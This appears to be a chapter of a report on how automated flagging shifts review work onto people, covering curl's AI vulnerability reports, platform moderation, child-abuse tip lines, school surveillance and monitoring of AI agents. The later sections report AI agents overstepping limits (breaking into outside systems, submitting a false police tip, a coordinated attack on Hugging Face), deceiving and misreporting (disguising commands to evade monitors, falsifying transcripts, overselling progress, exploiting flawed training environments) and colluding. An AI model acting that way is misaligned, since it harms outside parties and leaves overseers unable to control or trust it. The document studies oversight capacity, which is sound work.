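Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked only a little more than a quarter of the findings. Of those, 90.6% were real, a higher precision than most SOCs achieve. For each finding, the reviewers reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report. Maintainers had received an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity reports, including some unchecked ones that they had asked for, and had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

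By October the models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in about six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up, without human review. This shortens the wait, but maintainers now do the checking that Anthropic or its contractors did before. The *OSS Scanner* page says that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

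Curl joined, partly because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it, which is rare for curl. On November 5, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one delivery. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes feeding them to the team over several days to soften the impact. The team's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
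| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 91% of the scanner's findings were real defects, but only 11% were the vulnerabilities it claimed to have found. The 36 ordinary bugs resemble the SOC's benign triggers, which are real but don't need a security response. Curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, partly to cope with the load, so the 11% would have been higher a year earlier. The finding that was completely wrong came with a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about, so someone had to read the AI's fixes before accepting them. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later.

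The model also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. People use severity ratings to decide what to read first, so when nearly everything is rated at the top, they have to sort the queue again. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

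VulnCheck's harshest figure understates how often maintainers fix the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 37,966 findings in early November and only 217 marked as fixed, but most of the findings were still waiting for review or disclosure. In September, the ledger listed about 2,300 findings as either fixed or reported and still open, and 202 of them, or 9%, were fixed. The true share is probably higher, because the ledger misses some fixes. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own software.

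Delay adds to the work. Many people run similar tools on the same code, so the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. The reviewer's time is then largely wasted, even though the finding was correct. More than 1,600 of the findings had become duplicates by November, up from two in September.

Organizations that pay people to fix their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Corporate customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a related Anthropic product. Anthropic says this was largely because they could fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

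### From software flaws to misbehaving agents

Like curl, a company that installs a better AI monitor could get fewer bad alerts but more work. Suppose, using the times from the net-hours example, that a monitor raises 100 alerts a week, each takes five minutes to triage, and 10 need a 45-minute investigation. That is about 16 hours of work. If an improved monitor raises only 50 alerts, but 30 are plausible enough to investigate, the total rises to about 27 hours. The extra investigations may be worthwhile, but the company needs enough reviewers to do them. It would also help to record both the share of alerts that describe something that really happened and the share that deserved a response, because only the second measures how much of the reviewers' work was useful.

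Software flaws are easier to confirm than misbehavior by an AI agent. A good vulnerability report includes a program that anyone can run to trigger the flaw. An agent given the same task twice may behave differently the second time, and no test program can settle whether it meant to mislead its user or had permission to use a password. The curl project could also ask the public for help, which a company can't do with transcripts full of customers' data.

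In other ways the company is better off, because it controls its own agents, while curl can't stop strangers from scanning its code and a SOC can't retrain attackers. If half of the company's alerts concern agents that use passwords they happen to find, it can move the passwords. But once curl repairs a flaw, that flaw is gone, and Stenberg expects the reports to slow down eventually as the old flaws run out. The company's alerts may never run out, because its agents keep producing new transcripts and every change of model can bring new kinds of misbehavior.

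## What has automated flagging done to the work of content moderation?

Many security teams turn off a tool's ability to act on its own, as Target's did, but large social media platforms rely on it. Their monitors remove most forbidden posts without human approval, and a person may review the decision only if the user complains. Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules or the law, is therefore a good place to see who checks the decisions when a monitor acts first.

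Most of the public data on content moderation exists because of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation and undergo outside audits. They must also send a short explanation of every action that affects a user to a public database. In the second half of 2025, eight platforms sent 630 million explanations, about 3.4 million a day.

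The figures call for some caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms, even after the EU introduced standard templates. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported a lot of fully automatic moderation in one place but recorded their actions as not fully automatic in another. Comparing one platform's figures over time is safer than ranking platforms against each other.

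### How Facebook divides the work

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software. Rate limits stop accounts from posting as fast as bots do. Matching tools find copies of material Meta has already identified as forbidden. AI models assess new posts and can leave them up, show them to fewer people, remove them or send them to human reviewers. Software also ranks posts for reviewers by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

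In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The share varied enormously from rule to rule:

| Rule broken | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,944,000 | 99% | 62,000 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,000 | 94% | 185,000 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 87,000 |
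| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 470,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,356,000 | 15% | 1,156,000 |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 607,000 |
| **All rules, including others** | **23,800,000** | **81%** | **4,460,000** |

Spam accounts for nearly half of all removals, and bullying and violence account for 9%. Among the removals that software didn't make alone, spam accounts for only about 1%, and bullying and violence account for 40%. This fits Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks. One copy of a spam message is much like another, but somebody has to work out whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat or a joke between friends.

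The table leaves out posts that reviewers read and left up, and there may be a great many. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they think is illegal. Facebook's users sent about 654,000 such notices in those six months, and only 19% led Facebook to remove or block something. Meta says people judged all the notices except duplicates, which received the same decision as the original.

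Organizations that regulators have approved as "trusted flaggers" did better, with 317 removals from 401 notices. But that count excludes another 339 notices that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, and none of those led to a removal.

### The workforce and what automation spares it

Platforms employed large numbers of moderators well before current AI models existed. In *Behind the Screen* (2019), the information scholar Sarah Roberts described interviews with moderators from California to the Philippines. Many worked for contractors at low pay, under agreements that barred them from discussing the job. Meta also sent moderation work to Kenya to save money (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

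*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, groups moderators with people who label images, check accounts and do other small tasks that make software appear to work by itself. Gray and Suri describe a "paradox of automation's last mile," in which each task that machines take over leads to new tasks for people, just beyond what the machines can do.

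Facebook's matching tools depend on human review. A person may judge an image once, after which the software removes every copy it finds, and each removal counts as automatic. The person's contribution therefore looks tiny in the statistics, but the matching also spares people a lot of distress from reviewing the same image repeatedly.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child abuse in the United States, uses the same method. Once analysts have labeled a file, software recognizes later copies, so staff see fewer of them. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent it 55.7 million images and videos that year, of which only 21.2 million were unique. Images of one child have arrived more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

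People also couldn't review everything that users post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months. At five seconds each, reviewing even 100 billion pieces in that time would take around 290,000 full-time reviewers. Meta could not have had people review all of it, so most of the automated review did not replace human work, as with the company that never read its agents' transcripts.

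*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) cites the technology writer Charles Arthur, who says critics object when people do this traumatizing work, then object to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI does it. Heer thinks both human and AI moderation have serious problems because Meta chose to build platforms this large. Automation has also relieved moderators unevenly, since software handles most nudity on Facebook but moderators still read most of the threats and bullying that the platform removes.

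### Appeals as unpaid error correction

According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million platform decisions since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. When a platform restores a post that its monitor removed, the user has found a false alarm and helped correct it without pay. If each appeal took two minutes, users spent 5.5 million hours on them, as much as about 3,000 people working full time for a year. Some of the reversals correct human reviewers' mistakes, so not all 50 million were false alarms by monitors.

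Appeals can have a 30% reversal rate even when far fewer than 30% of decisions are wrong, because wronged users may be more likely to appeal. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, 24 of every 1,000 automatic removals are wrong. If 12 of the 24 wronged users appeal, and so do 28 of the other 976, then 12 of the 40 appeals should succeed, which is 30%.

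The other 12 wronged users in this example never appeal, and their posts stay down. A platform that counts only successful appeals therefore underestimates its mistakes and can make its record look better by making appeals harder to file. TikTok removed about 98 million uploads automatically in the first half of 2026. If its error rate was still 2.4%, about 2.3 million of those removals were wrong, or 13,000 a day.

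Users who lose an appeal can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes one such body, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The body also takes complaints about posts that a platform left up, so it can find missed cases as well as false alarms. Davies (2026) reported that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, or one every 22 minutes. That is a heavy load for a small organization, but platforms reject tens of millions of appeals, so nearly all users who lose inside the platform evidently stop there.

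### What happened when platforms cut moderators

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 lists 3,738, or 41% fewer, though that is 64 more than in the previous report. Software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in that half-year, up from 93.8% in the half-year before. Social Media Today also reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report.

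Some of this work may have moved instead of disappearing. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while the platforms turned to AI and relocated part of the activity. Dismissed TikTok moderators are contesting the cuts, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Gray and Suri's argument suggests that some of the lost jobs will return as labeling and checking work. The headcounts can't confirm this, because they don't separate people who judge posts from people who check the AI.

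Meta plans to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. The 90% in Hutchinson's headline seems to be a share of the work, not of the staff.

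Automating 90% of reviews could save much less than 90% of the hours. Suppose that 90 of every 100 posts are easy and take a reviewer 20 seconds each, while the other 10 take five minutes each. The easy posts take 30 minutes in total and the hard ones take 50. If AI handles all the easy posts, it does 90% of the reviews but saves only 37.5% of the time. If a company cut its staff by 90% because AI did 90% of the reviews, each remaining reviewer would have about six times as much work as before.

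Meta's employees and management disagree about how the change has gone. Employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" were left, some cut by half or two thirds. They said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. One employee kept trying to contact other teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Harrison Dupré also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

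Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's figure is an average, and a system can improve on average while getting worse on posts in Amharic or on jokes between friends. Mistakes can also become harder to get corrected even as they become rarer. If a platform makes 13% fewer mistakes but halves the team that fixes them, each remaining member has 74% more mistakes to fix. In that case, one would expect users to struggle to reach anyone who can help, as the employees say they now do.

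### Child abuse tips that nobody can use

Some flags leave the platform. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC makes the reports available to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies. Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* says the system is enormously valuable and leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders.

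Police struggle to decide which reports to investigate because many look alike until someone investigates them. The study's researchers interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. They write in Lawfare that officers believed they were spending time on reports they should have set aside, while overlooking some that looked minor but could have revealed ongoing abuse.

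Platforms have good reason to send too many reports. One of the researchers told reporters, in a story carried by KTVZ, that a company can be fined if it knows about abuse material and doesn't report it, so companies tend to report borderline images too. Police officers then spend time making the decisions the company avoided. In parts of the United States, police also need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed, so reporting a file without human review can save a moderator a minute but take up much more of an officer's time.

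Amazon provides the most extreme example. In 2025, its AI division sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data collected for training AI models. None of the reports identified a suspect or a location, and NCMEC called them "inactionable". Amazon said it didn't have those details because of how it had obtained the data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

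People at Amazon later reviewed the reports. They confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. That 0.4% precision is worse than the precision at the lower threshold in the million-session example. At one minute per report, the review would have taken about 18,000 hours. Amazon has retracted the false reports, and people now check what the scanner finds on the public web before the company reports it.

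The false alarms also misled people who never had to investigate one. Amazon's reports made up nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025. A reader could easily have taken that total as evidence of a huge number of AI-made abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

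Other companies' reports failed in less spectacular ways. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* lists NCMEC's complaints about eight of them:

- TikTok routinely reported material that had nothing to do with child abuse. When NCMEC objected, the company reportedly said it was busy with other priorities.
- Only 4% of Grindr's reports included a location, down from 35% a year earlier.
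- The police judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback to be unusable.
- X.AI's reports were more than 90% unusable at first, until the company sent them again with details of the users.

A better detector would have helped with TikTok's reports but not with Grindr's, because even a correct alert is little use to an officer who can't tell which country the child is in. By August 2026, NCMEC said that all eight companies had taken substantive steps to improve. The senator whose inquiry prompted the changes announced this, but several of the fixes are specific enough to check, such as Grindr's commitment to resend about 54,000 reports with more location information.

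### School software that reads pupils' messages

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. The alerts go to principals and counselors, who already have full-time jobs. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, the Associated Press reported in 2025. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework.

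A district can manage six alerts per school day, and most security teams would be pleased with a precision of about one third, but a false alarm in a school can mean calling a child out of class. Gaggle flagged photography students' work as nudity, and the students had to show officials the pictures to clear themselves. Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke that her school's software had flagged, and she spent a night in custody. Educators told the Associated Press that alerts had also let them help students who were in danger, and a school that prevents one suicide may reasonably accept hundreds of wasted conversations. False alarms do more harm if students learn to stop writing about their troubles where an adult might see them.

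Companies that sell school software can also pass work on to others. Lightspeed Systems, which makes a competing program, sent the CyberTipline 1,549 reports in 2025, and none contained usable location information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### When a chatbot company should call the police

AI companies now also have to decide when to report users' chatbot conversations to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been writing about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user because it did not see the credible and imminent threat that its rules required. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

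In this case, the monitor found the conversations, and people reviewed them eight months before the attack. The reviewers still had to judge whether the user was likely to attack someone. More accurate flagging would not have settled that, because many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and very few of them attack anyone.

Relaxing the criteria moves work from the company to the police. Suppose a company's reviewers confirm 10,000 accounts a year whose users describe violence in some detail, and five of these users will attack someone. If the company refers every account, and each takes the police two hours, they will spend 20,000 hours and visit about 2,000 people for each attacker. If it refers only the 500 most alarming accounts, the police will spend 1,000 hours, but it will probably miss some of the five attackers. Each mistaken referral also sends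 officers to the home of someone who may have been writing a novel, or who may have been in distress and told only a chatbot.

The police can sometimes resolve in minutes a case that a company's reviewers can't, because they can check whether a person owns guns or has come to their attention before. In Tumbler Ridge, they had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. A referral would have let them consider that history alongside the conversations, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

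## How much human review do AI monitors of other AI systems need today?

Routine monitoring of AI agents can take very little human review. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents sent people about seven alerts a day. A serious incident takes much more work, because people have to find out what happened, why, and whether it has happened elsewhere.

Three cases from 2026 show how much the need for human review varies. In March, OpenAI described the results of five months of routine monitoring. In September, Anthropic reported on a search of its stored transcripts for instances in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published a study of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

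| | OpenAI's coding monitor | Anthropic's search | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Tens of millions of runs | About 481 million transcripts | About 1,300 very long transcripts |
| Passed on for a closer look | About 1,000 moderate alerts, to people | 9.2 million transcripts, to Claude | Excerpts that AI agents chose, to the investigators |
| Human effort | Probably a few hours a day | Enough to read only a tiny fraction | Three people, six days on site |
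| Known gaps | Under 0.1% of coding traffic not covered, number of missed cases unknown | A January incident, found in August | A little of the agents' activity, and errors in the AI analysis |

### OpenAI's seven alerts a day

OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time. It read all of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions in a run, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It found agents that had disguised commands to get past a monitor and agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet. Many of the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from deliberate tests, and no alert reached the top severity. OpenAI said it had seen no real sabotage or scheming.

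A thousand alerts in 150 days is just under seven a day. At five minutes each, triage would take about 35 minutes a day. Even if every alert also needed a 45-minute investigation, the total would be less than six hours a day, which one person could manage.

Keeping reviewers available may take more labor than the reviewing itself. OpenAI said it sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. To have someone read them promptly at any hour, the company needs cover for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least four full-time people, though they can do other work between alerts.

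This alert rate is very low. If the monitor read 20 million runs, the least that "tens of millions" can mean, it sent 1 in 20,000 to people. METR allowed its own monitors to flag 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, OpenAI's reviewers would have received about a million false alarms, or 6,700 a day, and triage alone would have required more than 90 people.

The monitor may be good at filtering, since it used a strong model to read the whole record of each run. But OpenAI may also have set a high threshold for involving people, or the monitor may have missed a lot. The number of alerts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. At the stricter threshold in the million-session example, the reviewers had a short queue, but 400 harmful sessions a day went unflagged.

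The definition of a moderate alert probably explains part of OpenAI's low alert rate. Zhang found severe overselling in roughly 1% of coding sessions, 200 times that rate, and severe monitor evasion was about as common. The agents and users were different, and OpenAI may not count an exaggerated progress report as misalignment. A company that wanted people to review such reports would need a much larger team.

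### Evidence that the monitor isn't missing much

OpenAI said its monitor flagged every case that employees reported on their own, as well as some they hadn't reported. This check takes little extra work, because the employees were already using the agents, but it shows more when there are more reports. If employees reported 10 cases and the monitor caught all 10, its true-positive rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. If it caught 30 out of 30, the plausible minimum would rise to about 90%.

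Those minimums also hold only if employees' reports are a fair sample of the misbehavior. They probably aren't, since people notice a deleted folder more easily than a test that an agent has quietly weakened. The monitor could catch every case that employees report and still miss most of the subtle ones.

A queue can also be short because alerts never reach it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how this happened at Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on platforms for giving feedback on the company's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Those filters are meant to detect users who want help with weapons, not misbehaving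 agents, but the same fault could affect any monitor. Reviewers who see no alerts can't tell whether there is nothing to report or something has broken, unless someone regularly sends a test case through the whole system.

Coverage figures need similar care. OpenAI's 99.9% refers to internal coding traffic, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's work on monitoring internal agents had also missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

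The break-ins that Anthropic later found involved only seven runs, which a sample could easily miss. A company that samples 1 transcript in 500 would have about a 1.4% chance of picking at least one of those seven.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23 because OpenAI had just disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

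Reading those runs at five minutes each would have taken people 11,750 hours, so only an automated search could have finished in a day. But in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because nobody had run the search on those transcripts.

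Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude to review. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January incident came to light before this search and prompted it, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents it as something the search took until August to find. The article is probably right that few other developers could carry out a search on this scale.

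The totals don't show how many people read the transcripts, but the time required limits how much they could have read. At five minutes each, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would take about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for around 370 people. Finishing between the beginning of August and September 9, when Anthropic published the results, would have taken more than 3,000 people. Human readers can therefore have seen only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and Claude largely decided which ones they saw.

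How many hours people must spend on review depends on how often Claude wrongly passes a transcript on to them. About 1 in 1.3 million of the transcripts it reviewed belonged to one of the four incidents. If Claude had wrongly passed on 1 in 1,000 of the others, people would have received 9,200 false alarms, which would have taken 767 hours to triage. At 1 in 100,000, they would have received 92, about a day's work for one person.

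### Six weeks on three incidents

After finding the incidents, people had to interpret them. In each of the seven runs, the model had actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Researchers read the models' actions and written reasoning, restarted the models from chosen points with altered evidence, asked them follow-up questions, and examined their internal activity.

This work changed Anthropic's conclusion. On July 30, a week after the search began, the company had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September 9, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task. It regretted relying on what the models said they believed, and blamed this on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. They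 had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth, and METR's independent investigation was due to last at least eight weeks.

The July search found three incidents in a day, and Anthropic took another six weeks to interpret them. A company that bases its staffing on the number of alerts would miss nearly all of this work, because three incidents add little to the total. The work also requires people who understand how the models behave.

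### Months between an incident and its discovery

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a smaller case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of the cases. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, and they then had to find the tip in their records and check what had happened to it.

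Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unwanted action, and describes the effects of the cases found so far as minimal. The cases still made work for people, since Anthropic briefed the White House about those involving government websites and notified each agency.

The September search was for break-ins, and a false tip is much less serious, so the search could easily have missed this case. Old transcripts may contain several kinds of harm, but a search finds only those that someone thought to describe. Each new concern may require another search of the same transcripts, and people then have to check another set of alerts.

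Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three break-ins. The monitor that reads internal agents' transcripts after the fact would have caught two. In the third, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions.

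However, hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In one of the two incidents the monitor caught, it raised the alarm because the model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but people would then have to handle both sets of alerts.

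The filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three incidents. They flagged more than 40% of the steps in every transcript. But Anthropic doesn't use them in security evaluations, where the models are supposed to attack things and the filters would flag nearly everything. After the incidents, Anthropic built a narrower monitor that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When this monitor flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm now interrupts a test and takes up a reviewer's time.

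### A backlog at Anthropic

Anthropic's training environments provide direct evidence that AI monitors can produce alerts faster than people can review them. These environments are automatically scored practice tasks that the company uses to train its models. Some are broken, and others let a model score well by cheating, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for such flaws.

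By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each one the monitors flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could filter out or fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of these environments and reinstated the flagged ones only after someone had fixed them.

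Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but the reviewers may have been tired of false alarms or may not have known the environments well enough to see the flaw. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more flaws but will probably slow each decision.

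Anthropic suspects that the flaws that remained after these mistakes may have contributed to the break-ins. If so, closing correct alerts too quickly in the spring may have led to many more hours of investigation in the summer than it saved.

Unlike curl's maintainers, Anthropic could at least slow down the work it had to review. But at the end of August, some high-risk environments were still out of use because nobody had yet reviewed them by hand. An overloaded review team can therefore delay projects even if its queue looks manageable.

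### Three investigators and a thousand pages

The Hugging Face incident involved far more agents than the break-ins at Anthropic. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people tried to understand the incident.

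Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They began with about 285 transcripts. After they questioned how complete their data were, OpenAI gave them a broader set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

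Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even a transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours to read at an ordinary speed. At that length, reading all 1,300 would take about 68,000 hours, or almost 11 years for three people working full time.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. That is expensive for six days on site, but 68,000 hours of human reading at $60 an hour would have cost about $4 million. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of excerpts for the investigators to examine.

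The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, reading it once would take at least 33 hours, almost a quarter of the 144 hours that three people working eight-hour days have in six days on site. Checking it took even longer, because transcript excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text, and the agents' reports were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. METR says the investigators had to defer substantially to the agents.

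They did find several errors:

- An agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A third summarized an episode in which one of the attacking agents had submitted a harmful code change with an innocent-looking description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

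The investigators had another agent review the last of these. It wrote that the first summary might have overstated how worrying the behavior was, which put the second review even further from the investigators' view than the first summary. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and a second copy of the same model is likely to do the same.

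The investigators also had a reason to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since the attacking agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.

Sampling helped with some questions, such as how much of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The investigators took 100 random messages, looked for the runs that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A hundred cases are enough to estimate a share like this, but someone still has to read an agent's transcript to find out whether a particular story about that agent is true.

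METR judged that a human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The investigators accepted a less reliable account because the practical alternative was to leave most of the material unread. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

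Giving reviewers more time with each record may not make their judgments reliable. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with 90 minutes per research record barely beat chance at finding deliberate flaws. Spending 90 minutes on each of OpenAI's seven daily alerts would take about ten hours a day. Two people could do that, but their verdicts wouldn't be very reliable if the misbehavior were as well hidden as those flaws.

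### As agents become harder to monitor

All three cases relied on agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor used it to identify what an agent was trying to do, and it helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack understand why agents had joined in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this source of information is getting weaker.

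The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

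The institute's findings concern what models can do, often under instruction, and don't show that agents in ordinary use hide their reasoning on purpose. But reviewers lose information even when missing reasoning wasn't hidden deliberately. Suppose an agent uses a password that nobody gave it. If its reasoning mentions that the sales team always uses that password for this report, the reviewer knows to ask the sales team. If the transcript contains only the login, the reviewer has to find the database's owner and work out the rest.

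In the net-hours example, investigations took 15 hours a week. If missing reasoning doubled that time, the company's saving of 5 hours would become a loss of 10, even with the same traffic and number of alerts.

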